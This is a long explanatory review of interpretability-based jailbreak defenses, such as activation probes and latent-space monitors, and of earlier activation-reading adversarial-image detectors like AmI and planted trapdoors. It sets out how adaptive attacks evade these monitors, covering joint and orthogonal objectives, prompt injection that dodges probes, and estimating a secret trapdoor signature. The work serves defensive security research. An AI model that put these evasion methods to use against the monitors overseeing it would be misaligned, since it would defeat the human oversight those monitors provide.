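# Interpretability-based jailbreak defenses and attacks that work by other internal routes

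## What an interpretability-based defense assumes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers mostly fight jailbreaks by filtering what users send, filtering what the model returns, or training it on more examples of refusal, none of which requires looking inside the model. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. If researchers can use it to work out what happens inside a model during a successful jailbreak, a defender can monitor that event, block it, or retrain the model so that the event no longer leads to a harmful answer.

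Attackers can reword a request in many ways, but the same network processes every version. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, describe the hope that a monitor inside the network might therefore detect harmful behavior where it originates, before it reaches the output. Whether that works depends on whether the model has only one internal way of producing the harmful answer, which defenders can rarely check.

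### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the network holds for one token at one layer is an activation. In the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds to what it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

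$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms each token's activation separately. A late activation is therefore a sum of many contributions, and different contributions can add up to similar totals.

Many concepts seem to vary along a direction in a model's activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present. The best-known safety example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. This direction helps cause refusal. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts vary along directions as a hypothesis with known exceptions, and caution that a direction that can steer refusal may not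 capture everything about how the model represents it.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, then scores new activations by how far they lie along the resulting direction. A defender needs examples of the thing to detect to train a probe, but an out-of-distribution detector needs only activations from ordinary use. It learns what normal activations look like, for instance by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to them, and flags new activations that fall too far outside that distribution.

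### Attackers and measures

How well a defense holds up depends on what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its activations, from two levels of black-box access, where the attacker sees either the probabilities the model assigns to outputs or only the finished text. White-box access also permits embedding attacks, which alter the numerical vectors fed to the model instead of choosing real words. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this, but a customer using a chat window cannot. Researchers use embedding attacks to estimate the worst case.

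An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. Against a monitor, it usually searches for inputs that both bring the model closer to the harmful answer and lower the monitor's score. These two goals may conflict, and the degree of conflict is quite informative about the defense.

A common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate depends on who judges the answers, and Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be fooled, so rates from different studies are not strictly comparable.

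Monitors are usually evaluated by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. The defender sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags at most, for example, 1% of harmless cases, then measures the share of harmful cases it catches. The limit matters because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. On a million harmless requests, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms and a 5% rate means 50,000. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors that read activations, uses 5% for comparison with earlier results and 1% as the more realistic setting for deployment.

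A monitor's recall can fall sharply once the attacker adapts to it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A probe on one layer of the model Qwen3-4B caught every plain injection at a 5% false positive rate. A white-box attack optimized against that probe cut its recall to 0.475, and the model still followed the injected instructions. The attack changed the activations that the probe reads, but it barely affected a separate classifier that reads only the text, whose recall went from 0.625 to 0.600.

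Neither the evasion rate nor the rate of harmful answers is enough alone, since an attack can evade a monitor simply by ruining the harmful answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) therefore also counts joint successes, where the answer is harmful and the detector does not flag it. Against HiddenDetect, a detector that compares activations with a reference vector, an adaptive attack obtained harmful answers in 81% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. The joint rates were 78% and 90%, so almost all the harmful answers went undetected.

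### Accompaniment, control and necessity

Suppose researchers have found a feature inside a model that seems to matter for jailbreaks. What they know about it could be any of three quite different things:

- **Accompaniment:** the feature appears when known attacks succeed.
- **Control:** changing the feature changes the model's behavior.
- **Necessity:** harmful behavior cannot occur without the feature.

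Accompaniment is the easiest to show. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) studied seven jailbreak methods on five models. It measured how harmless each jailbreak looked to probes, and how far the jailbreak had shifted a few components that push the model towards agreeing or refusing. The two measurements were positively correlated in every model, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The paper rightly cautions that accurate probes do not show that the model relies on what the probes detect. It then suggests that the patterns could support defenses against new jailbreaks, but correlations across seven known methods are far too little evidence for that. The data also include successful attacks whose activations stayed close to those of openly harmful requests.

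Blocking the features that activate most strongly during a jailbreak may not restore refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes four successful attacks and the three features that each one activated most strongly. The researchers set those features to zero, expecting the model to refuse again, but it did not in any of the four cases. The features may have played no part in the attacks' success, or something else may have taken over once they were gone. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, but under either one, a defense that blocked only those features would have failed.

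Showing that part of a model's internal state controls a behavior requires a successful intervention. The standard tool is activation patching, which involves running the model on two inputs, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two versions that are easy to confuse. Copying state from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether the copied state is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state that was replaced was necessary to maintain it.

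"Necessary" there means only necessary for the prompts in the experiment, whereas a defender needs a feature that is necessary on every input an attacker could send. Only then are other routes ruled out, because an attacker who removes the feature to fool a monitor also removes the harmful behavior. Bailey and colleagues put the point geometrically. If only activations along a single "harmfulness direction" could produce harmful output, no attack could both succeed and fool a classifier reading that direction. But if many separate regions of activation space can produce harmful output, a monitor may not cover them all.

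A component can control a behavior without being necessary for it, because networks often contain alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit in which a component C switches on if either A or B is on. When both are on, knocking out A changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant. If every attack in a sample happened to use A alone, knocking out A would stop them all, and A would look indispensable. Both results are correct for the inputs tested, but neither shows that B alone can switch on C.

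Such alternatives exist in real language models. Researchers have found backup attention heads that do little until another head is disabled, then take over part of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Observing the model with no heads disabled would give little hint that the backup heads could do this.

Known attacks are also a poor sample of possible ones, because they are just the inputs that people happened to find, often on a few models and with a few methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, limits the conclusion of a patching experiment to "the tested distribution". According to the text, a proposed circuit needs several kinds of support before anyone trusts it: restoring the state brings the behavior back, removing it destroys the behavior, a simpler replacement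 preserves the behavior, and the effect carries over to new examples. This evidence is still not enough for security, since new examples in an experiment tend to resemble the old ones, while an attacker can search for inputs that don't.

Jailbreaks probably work by more than one internal route. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that different jailbreaks get around refusal through different mechanisms. Models also appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

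### A toy example

A hypothetical model's internal state consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the model produces harmful output exactly when $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2$. Every known jailbreak puts the model at $(2, 0.2)$. A defender notices that a high $h_1$ accompanies all of them. Lowering $h_1$ from 2 to 1 while leaving $h_2$ alone reduces the sum to 1.2 and stops the harmful output, so the defender has also shown that $h_1$ controls the output in these attacks. A monitor that flags $h_1 > 1$ catches every known attack.

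It misses $(0.8, 1.4)$, where the sum is again 2.2. If the defender adds a second monitor that flags $h_2 > 1$, the two monitors together catch both attacks but still miss $(1, 1)$.

With these thresholds, the monitors miss only one harmful state, $(1, 1)$. But the thresholds must also keep false positives within a limit, and the first monitor already flags harmless states such as $(1.1, 0.3)$. If the defender raises both thresholds to 1.2 to reduce false positives, the single missed point grows into a triangle of missed states with corners at $(0.8, 1.2)$, $(1.2, 0.8)$ and $(1.2, 1.2)$. Lowering both thresholds to 0.9 would catch every harmful state, but the monitors would also flag even more harmless ones.

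A monitor that flags any sum of 2 or more catches every harmful output and raises no false alarms. It works because necessity holds by construction, meaning that harmful output requires the sum to reach 2, whatever mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ produces it. In a real model, each layer's activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the defender doesn't know the rule in advance.

### Weak tests, suppression and bypass

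Defenses that looked secure often fail against later attacks, and the reason is often that the attacks in the first evaluation were poorly optimized. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the attacker found a new internal route. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 12 included circuit breakers, which train a model to scramble its own activations on harmful requests. They also included Spotlighting, which doesn't target activations at all, but adds markers to the prompt so that the model can tell untrusted material from the user's instructions. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. This difference shows how weak the stock attacks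 were, but isn't evidence about internal routes.

The same paper concludes that testing cannot prove a defense robust, because an evaluation can only try hard to break the defense and fail. This also applies to claims of necessity. A failed attack is some evidence that no usable alternative exists if the attack was determined and adaptive, but almost none if it was halfhearted.

To learn how a successful attack got through, researchers have to look at the targeted mechanism, the internal feature or process that the defense monitors, blocks or strengthens. A suppression attack weakens the mechanism, while a bypass works through activations the mechanism doesn't cover. Either can turn up after a weak test, since that term describes the earlier evaluation rather than what the attack does inside the model.

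Suppression and bypass are easiest to tell apart when the defense strengthens something that holds back harmful answers, such as a refusal signal. Researchers can measure the signal during a successful attack and compare it with its level when the model refuses the same request without the attack. If the signal dropped and restoring it brings back the refusal, the attack worked by suppression. If the model gives the harmful answer even though the signal is just as strong, the attack bypassed it. A drop alone is weaker evidence of suppression, because something else may have caused the harmful answer.

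Monitors are harder to diagnose because suppression and bypass both produce a low score. In the toy example, the move from $(2, 0.2)$ to $(0.8, 1.4)$ lowers $h_1$, and someone who measured only $h_1$ would call it suppression. But resetting $h_2$ to 0.2 brings the sum down to 1.0 and ends the harmful output, so the attack is a bypass that depended on $h_2$, which the monitor did not measure. In a real model, researchers might train a new probe on the activations of the successful attack to see whether the concept is still readable somewhere the old monitor did not cover. Barez and colleagues caution that a working probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, and that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent.

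This leaves two questions about any defense of this type. The first is whether an attacker can use other internal routes. Such routes are not guaranteed to exist. Bailey and colleagues, who beat a wide range of monitors, also searched for embedding attacks that would preserve a model's behavior while making its activations nearly perpendicular to their usual values. Once the activations differed from the originals as much as those of two unrelated prompts differ from each other, the output was mostly incoherent. They call this negative result tentative because a better search might do more, but it suggests that an attacker cannot change activations arbitrarily and still get the same behavior.

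The other question is whether the defense itself drives attackers onto those routes. Barez and colleagues warn in general terms that once researchers publish the circuit behind refusal, attackers with access to the model can craft queries that do not activate it. Testing whether a defense has this effect requires comparing activations recorded during attacks on the same model with and without the defense. If attacks on the undefended model already used the other route, the defense merely left it open. If attacks move there only after the defense is in place, the defense probably pushed them. An adaptive attack on a monitor has a direct reason to change routes, because lowering the monitor's score is one of its goals. When the defender has retrained the model and the attacker only wants a harmful answer, the attack has no such goal, so a change of route is stronger evidence of the defense's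 effect.

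## Detectors of adversarial images that read internal features

Researchers attacked monitors of internal activations in image classifiers years before chatbots had such monitors. An image classifier is a network that takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. The alteration is called a perturbation, and researchers limit its size, for example by capping how much any one pixel's value may change.

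An adversarial image attack succeeds when the model misclassifies the image, much as a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer. Misclassification is easier to judge because the researchers know the true class. In both cases, the defender tries to recognize the attack from the model's activations.

### Imitating another image's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, gave an early reason for doubt. Previous attacks had aimed only at the final class, but theirs aimed at a hidden layer. They took a source image and a guide image of a different class, then searched for a slightly altered source whose activations matched the guide's:

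$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\phi_k(I)$ is the activation of image $I$ at layer $k$, and $I_s$ and $I_g$ are the source and the guide. The constraint keeps every pixel within $\delta$ of its original value, where $\delta$ is usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, an altered photograph of a car produced nearly the same activations as a photograph of a dog, though a person would still see only the car.

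The network tends to assign the altered image to the guide's class because every later layer computes from the imitated one, even though the search does not use the class. It did so for 95% of 100 random pairs of source and guide images, and it never assigned the altered image to the source's class.

Such activations may look too normal for a detector to flag. At a late layer, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbors in 71% of pairs, and at least two in common in 95%. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations around each guide. The altered images fitted it about as well as natural images did, while adversarial images made by targeting the class alone fitted much worse. An out-of-distribution detector on that layer might therefore catch images that target only the class and miss those that imitate a guide, though the paper left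 building detectors to future work.

The imitation was weaker in early layers. Pictures that the researchers reconstructed from early-layer activations resembled the source, while those from late layers resembled the guide, so a detector that compared layers might have detected the mismatch. The imitation does not seem to require training. The same method cut the distance to the guide at the late layer to 12% of its original value in the trained network, and to between 12% and 26% in a network with random weights, depending on how the weights were drawn.

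Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, applied a faster method of the same kind to face recognition. Many face recognition systems store an average activation for each enrolled person and accept a new photograph if its activation is close enough. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) alters a photograph slightly until its activation falls within that limit. The researchers tried to make photographs of 12 people pass for each of about 2,600 others. Every attempt succeeded against systems that compared activations, and about 98% succeeded against the same network used as an ordinary classifier. However, an attack on a system that compares activations only has to produce a close enough activation, while an attack on a classifier with a detector has to cause a misclassification and also evade the detector.

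### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested whether attackers could fool a classifier and evade a detector at the same time. It covered ten detectors from seven recent papers, each based on a property that seemed to separate adversarial images from natural ones. Three of the detectors read hidden layers, and most of the others examined the pixels or checked how stable the classifier's output was.

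The study used three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and runs a white-box adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but doesn't know its parameters or have the exact training data.

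Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three forced the attacker to use slightly larger perturbations, and two helped only on simple images. The limited-knowledge attacker matters only for detectors that withstood the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one. Carlini and Wagner trained substitutes for these detectors, attacked the substitutes, and found that the resulting images usually fooled the originals too.

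One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flagged images whose predicted class kept changing. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first white-box attack. The researchers found that the attack's objective was numerically hard to optimize, and a reformulated attack succeeded 98% of the time. This was still the only detector they did not consider completely broken, because evading it on color photographs took a perturbation about five times larger, though still invisible.

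The choice of images also made some detectors look better than they were. One detector relied on a statistical difference between clean and adversarial images in MNIST, a collection of small gray handwritten digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which standard attacks change slightly. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

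A detector that read the last hidden layer also worked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. It flagged an image if its activation was far from those of training images in the class the network had assigned. On MNIST, evading it required nearly twice the usual perturbation, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attackers who did not know about it, because 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. Sabour and colleagues had similarly found that imitating another image's internal features often required visible changes to handwritten digits, though they had trouble with some CIFAR-10 images too.

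Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". The ten detectors relied on properties that appeared in the attacks their designers tested, but attacks could succeed without those properties. Carlini and Wagner measured detection rates and perturbation sizes but did not examine where the evasive images lay in activation space, so their results don't show what happened inside the network when a detector that read hidden layers failed.

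### A detector attached to a hidden layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed the most direct of the three hidden-layer designs in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a classifier as usual, froze its weights, and made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then attached a small second network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers and trained it to distinguish the activations of the originals from those of the copies. The second network outputs the estimated probability that an image is adversarial.

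They considered an adaptive attacker who balances fooling the classifier against lowering the detector's output. Their training procedure generates new attacks of this type as the detector changes, and they reported that it hardened the detector against the attack.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the basic version and confirmed that it caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of images made with their stronger attack, which was also designed without knowledge of the detector, but it wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. They found the detector very hard to train, so another team might have done somewhat better. The white-box attack evaded it completely. The average perturbation grew by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227 in Euclidean distance, and the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

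The attacker did not need access to that particular detector either. When the researchers trained two detectors on separate halves of the data, 84% of the images that evaded one also evaded the other, and slightly larger perturbations raised this to 98%. Keeping a detector's parameters secret would therefore apparently have protected it very little. None of these results directly tests the hardened version, because the rebuilt detector did not include the hardening training.

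Later detectors of the same type also failed. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked four that nobody had yet broken. One of them, Dense Layer Analysis, trains a detector on the activations of an image classifier's dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They observed that the change to an image that best fools the classifier often points in nearly the opposite direction from the change that best fools the detector, so an attack that pursues both goals at once can keep undoing its own progress. Their method works on one goal at a time and avoids changes that disturb the other. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% in all four cases, and the detectors did worse than random guessing.

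Some images fooled both the classifier and the detector, even though the two goals conflicted at each step. A defender might look for such a conflict, but it doesn't show that no image can achieve both goals.

### AmI and the dispute over it

These detectors learned from examples of attacks, without any account of how the classifier works. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, started from such an account, which makes their detector, AmI, the closest of these cases to interpretability-based defenses for chatbots. They proposed that a face-recognition network identifies ordinary photographs mainly from features that people also recognize, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Adversarial photographs, on this view, work through other neurons that have no such meaning. (A neuron here is a single unit in a layer, whose value is one component of the activation.)

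To find the neurons tied to the nose, for example, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and kept the neurons whose values changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the neurons whose values changed by no more than the median. They called the neurons that passed both tests "witnesses" for the nose. Each layer had 64 to 4,096 neurons, and fewer than 20 of them were witnesses for any one facial feature.

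AmI then runs a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons with unusually high values. A witness with value $v$ becomes

$$v' = \left(\varepsilon + 1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer. The paper set $\varepsilon$ to 1.15 and $\beta$ to 60. The multiplier always lies between 1.15 and 2.15, and a smaller $\beta$ brings it closer to 2.15. Both networks classify each photograph, and AmI flags it as adversarial if they disagree.

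In tests with seven kinds of attack, AmI caught 94% of adversarial photographs and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. None of the attacks was designed to evade it. The results also do not confirm the idea behind the defense, because an adversarial image that has only just crossed into the wrong class may change class again under almost any disturbance of the network, whether or not it relied on meaningless neurons. When the researchers left out the nose witnesses, detection hardly changed, but false positives rose to 27%.

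In reply, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that AmI could be evaded by an attack that ignored the defense when altering images. The attack chose a wrong identity at random, altered a photograph until the original network assigned it that identity with high confidence, and then checked whether AmI's second network agreed. If it did not, the attack tried another identity. The median number of attempts was 25, and the attack eventually succeeded for every photograph. AmI detected 0% of the final images, compared with the 9.9% of ordinary photographs that it flags by mistake.

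This is more compatible with the original 94% than it looks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 3% of attempts succeeded and AmI detected the other 97%. A high detection rate per attempt offers little protection when the attacker can run a copy of AmI privately and discard the failures. It would offer more if the attacker could only submit photographs to a live system, because the attacker would typically set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding.

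Carlini's successful images show that the second network can still give the wrong identity after AmI strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons, which AmI's designers had assumed would be rare. There are at least two possible explanations. The images may have made the witnesses respond as they would to the wrong person, as in the imitation attacks, or the second network may have been too similar to the first. Carlini recorded only the two networks' answers, and telling these explanations apart would require measuring the witnesses during the attack.

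Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defended the method in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, but found that its performance depends heavily on $\beta$. With the published value of 60, AmI caught only 19% and 40% of images in two versions of an attack that adds a patch to the photograph, compared with the 97% and 98% originally reported. Setting $\beta$ to 8 reproduced the published figures, and other attacks needed values between 12 and 19. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI caught all the images made with Carlini's code that it had missed at 60.

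The change in $\beta$ raises the multiplier from about 1.23 to about 1.78 for a witness whose value is five standard deviations above the minimum, so the second network differs much more from the first. But the images in this test had passed a check against the old second network. An adaptive attacker facing $\beta = 5$ would check new images against $\beta = 5$ and keep only those that passed, or optimize against both networks directly. Ma and colleagues did neither, so their result shows only that old attacks can fail against a changed defense. A defender also cannot choose a different $\beta$ for each attack without knowing which attack is coming.

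They also objected that Carlini had counted only the cases that AmI missed. The objection would be fair if Carlini were estimating how often AmI catches a single attempt. But an attacker who can retry needs only one miss per photograph, and Carlini found one for each.

In a follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the attack code to produce 6,705 images. With $\beta$ at 5, the setting that restored detection, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that the original network had misclassified. It also flagged 4,948 (about 92%) of the 5,385 that the network had classified correctly. Those 5,385 images were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so the false positive rate in ordinary use might differ. Still, a detector that flags 93% of all images in a test will catch most of the adversarial ones. The claim that the new setting defeats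 Carlini's attack rests on three images that had evaded AmI with $\beta$ at 60. Even if an adaptive attack on the new setting failed, a detector with a false positive rate near 92% would be useless.

### Probes at every layer

AmI compares the final answers of two networks. A defender could instead compare what different layers of a single network represent, where the imitation attacks had left a mismatch. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this approach in 2024, training a probe at each of many layers to predict an image's class and combining the predictions. When an ordinary attack changed the network's final answer, probes in earlier layers often still gave the true class.

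Bailey and colleagues tested whether this holds against an attacker who knows about the probes. They used a deep image classifier, ResNet-152, that reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and trained 52 linear probes on it, one after each block of layers. They altered 100 images, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, to make the network assign them all to one wrong class. One version of the attack targeted only the network's output, and the other also targeted the average prediction of the probes.

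Consistent with the earlier finding, the output-only attack left the accuracy of probes in the early layers largely intact but reduced accuracy towards the end of the network. The early probes were less accurate than later ones to begin with. When the attack also targeted the probes, the accuracy of most of them dropped to 0% under the same limit on perturbation size.

This comparison is relevant to whether a defense pushes attackers onto other internal routes, because only the attacker's goal changed and the network stayed the same. The attack mostly altered late layers when its goal left out the probes, and altered early layers as well when the goal included them. Attacks had therefore preserved early activations because their goal did not require changing them, and the network could still produce the wrong class after those activations changed.

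An accuracy of 0% is well below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The attack had steered most of the probes to a wrong class. The experiment did not include new probes trained on the attacked images, so it does not show whether the true class was still readable along other directions.

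## Trapdoors planted in image classifiers

The detectors in the previous section looked for differences that adversarial images happened to leave in a network's activations. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) created such a difference on purpose by training a weakness into an image classifier that attack algorithms would tend to find. They then monitored the activations for signs that someone had used it. They called the weakness a trapdoor and compared it to a honeypot, which in security is a decoy left exposed to attract intruders.

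The defender builds a trapdoor into the classifier, so they know what triggers it and which activations it produces. Most other interpretability-based defenses depend on a mechanism that researchers had to discover and may have misunderstood. If an attack succeeds despite a trapdoor, it can't be because the defender misunderstood the mechanism.

### Planting and monitoring the trapdoor

The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that a particular pattern later triggers a particular answer. To protect the class "truck", for example, the defender takes random training images of other things, blends a faint pattern into each, and labels them all "truck". In the simplest version, the pattern is a square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, mixed in at 10% strength. The defender then trains the classifier on the clean and altered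 images together:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(y, F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \, \ell(y_t, F_\theta(x+\Delta))$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the classifier, $x$ is a clean image of class $y$, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and $y_t$ is the protected class. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly, and the second trains it to output "truck" whenever the pattern appears. The trained classifiers did so for at least 97% of images with the pattern.

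An attacker who wants a classifier to label an image "truck" usually starts with an image of something else and repeatedly changes its pixels in whichever direction most increases the network's confidence in that label. The trapdoor is a small pattern that produces the label when added to almost any image, so the search tends to end near that pattern even if the attacker doesn't know about it.

The defender records the trapdoor's signature, which is the average activation of images that contain the pattern:

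$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,g(x+\Delta)\,]$$

where $g(x)$ is the activation just before the network's final step. When the classifier later assigns a new image to the protected class, the detector computes the cosine similarity between that image's activation and the signature:

$$\cos(g(x), S_\Delta) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S_\Delta}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert S_\Delta\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The detector rejects the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

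Shan and colleagues tested the defense on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. They also protected every class at once by planting a different pattern for each, which meant 1,283 trapdoors in the face recognition network, one per person. Protecting every class lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about one percentage point across the four tasks.

At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at least 93.8% of adversarial images across six standard attacks when one class was protected, and at least 94.0% when all classes were protected. With one class protected, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.98 for every attack. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

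The researchers also ran the attacks on classifiers without trapdoors. Before detection, attacks succeeded about equally often on both kinds of classifier. Adversarial images clearly resembled the signature more than ordinary images did, but only on the classifiers with trapdoors. Planting the trapdoor had therefore moved standard attacks onto the one internal route that the defender was monitoring.

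### Sufficient but not necessary

Shan and colleagues also proved a theorem about the trapdoor. Roughly, if an adversarial image's activation points in nearly the same direction as that of the same image with the pattern added, the classifier will very probably give the protected class. This makes the trapdoor a sufficient route to misclassification, but they state that it is not a necessary one and that they have no proof that attackers will always follow it. Their evidence that attackers follow it came mainly from the six standard attacks, none of which tried to avoid it.

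Some of their other experiments could suggest that attacks had few alternatives to the trapdoor. They retrained copies of the protected classifiers to remove the trapdoor, then used the copies to make adversarial images. On traffic signs, the detector flagged only about 7% of these images, but across all tasks tested, no more than 6.7% of them fooled the protected classifier. Images made using the original classifiers, which had no trapdoor, fooled the protected ones at most 3% of the time.

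These experiments only test whether images made for one network also work on another. Attacks that aim for a specific wrong class often transfer poorly between separately trained networks, with or without trapdoors. An attacker who has the protected classifier can instead use it directly to search for images that avoid the trapdoor.

### The joint objective

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, did exactly this. The first attack used a standard joint objective, which rewards an altered image both for fooling the classifier and for keeping the detector's score low:

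$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(y, F_\theta(x+\delta)) - c\,\cos\big(g(x+\delta), S_\Delta\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has the same per-pixel limit, $\epsilon$, that Shan and colleagues used. The first term grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true class $y$, the second subtracts the detector's score, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

This attack reduced the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Shan and colleagues had tried the same objective without success. They had reported an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, even with perturbations 6.3 times larger. Their evaluation was therefore a weak test, though Carlini could not explain why their attempt had failed.

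The joint objective also requires the attacker to choose $c$, which is easy to get wrong. If $c$ is too small, the search keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image. If $c$ is too large, the search produces images that pass the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, since the attack uses its limited pixel changes on a goal it has already reached. They add that the best $c$ may change during a single search, in which case no fixed value works.

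Carlini's second attack avoided the problem by pursuing one goal at a time, as the method of Bryniarski and colleagues later did. It tried to fool the detector only while the classifier already misclassified the image. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and it caught none of the images at a 10% false positive rate. Carlini broke the defense two and a half hours after first reading the code.

An AUC of 0.02 means that the adversarial images almost always resembled the trapdoor less than ordinary images did. A defender could instead flag images with unusually low similarity to the trapdoor, and on these images the reversed detector would have an AUC of 0.98. But an attacker who expected this could stop lowering the similarity once it was in the ordinary range.

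### Why the two goals were compatible

Any usable version of the defense must let the classifier recognize photographs of real trucks without setting off the detector. Some activations therefore produce the answer "truck" without resembling the signature, so an attacker can in principle fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. Carlini's attack showed that a small change to a picture of something else can produce such an activation.

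The geometry of the network's last step also helps the attacker. The classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the entries of $g(x)$, so the protected class occupies a region of activation space with flat boundaries, but the detector covers only a cone around a single line.

The training objective does not remove the rest of that region. Its second term rewards the network for responding to the pattern, but no term penalizes responses to other small changes. The trapdoor added an easy route for attackers but left the others open, so the defense worked only while attackers took the easiest route.

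The low monitor score here shows that the attack worked by bypass rather than suppression, though in most cases such a score cannot distinguish the two. The trapdoor pushes images towards the wrong class, so suppressing it would not by itself cause an error. The network also computes the class from the same activation that the detector reads, so whatever caused the error must be present in that activation, and it did not resemble the signature.

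Standard attacks on the protected classifier still fell into the trapdoor, so the defense did not force attackers onto this other route. Attacks avoided the trapdoor only when they were also designed to evade the detector. It is unclear whether those attacks then used the same weaknesses that attacks use in an unprotected classifier, because Carlini measured only how far the evasive images were from the signature.

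### Keeping the signature secret

Shan and colleagues assumed that an attacker might have the classifier but not the detector, and they claimed that the defense would also hold against an attacker who did not know the signature. Carlini estimated the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting activations. Most ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so this average is close to the signature, and the attacker can use it in place of the real one.

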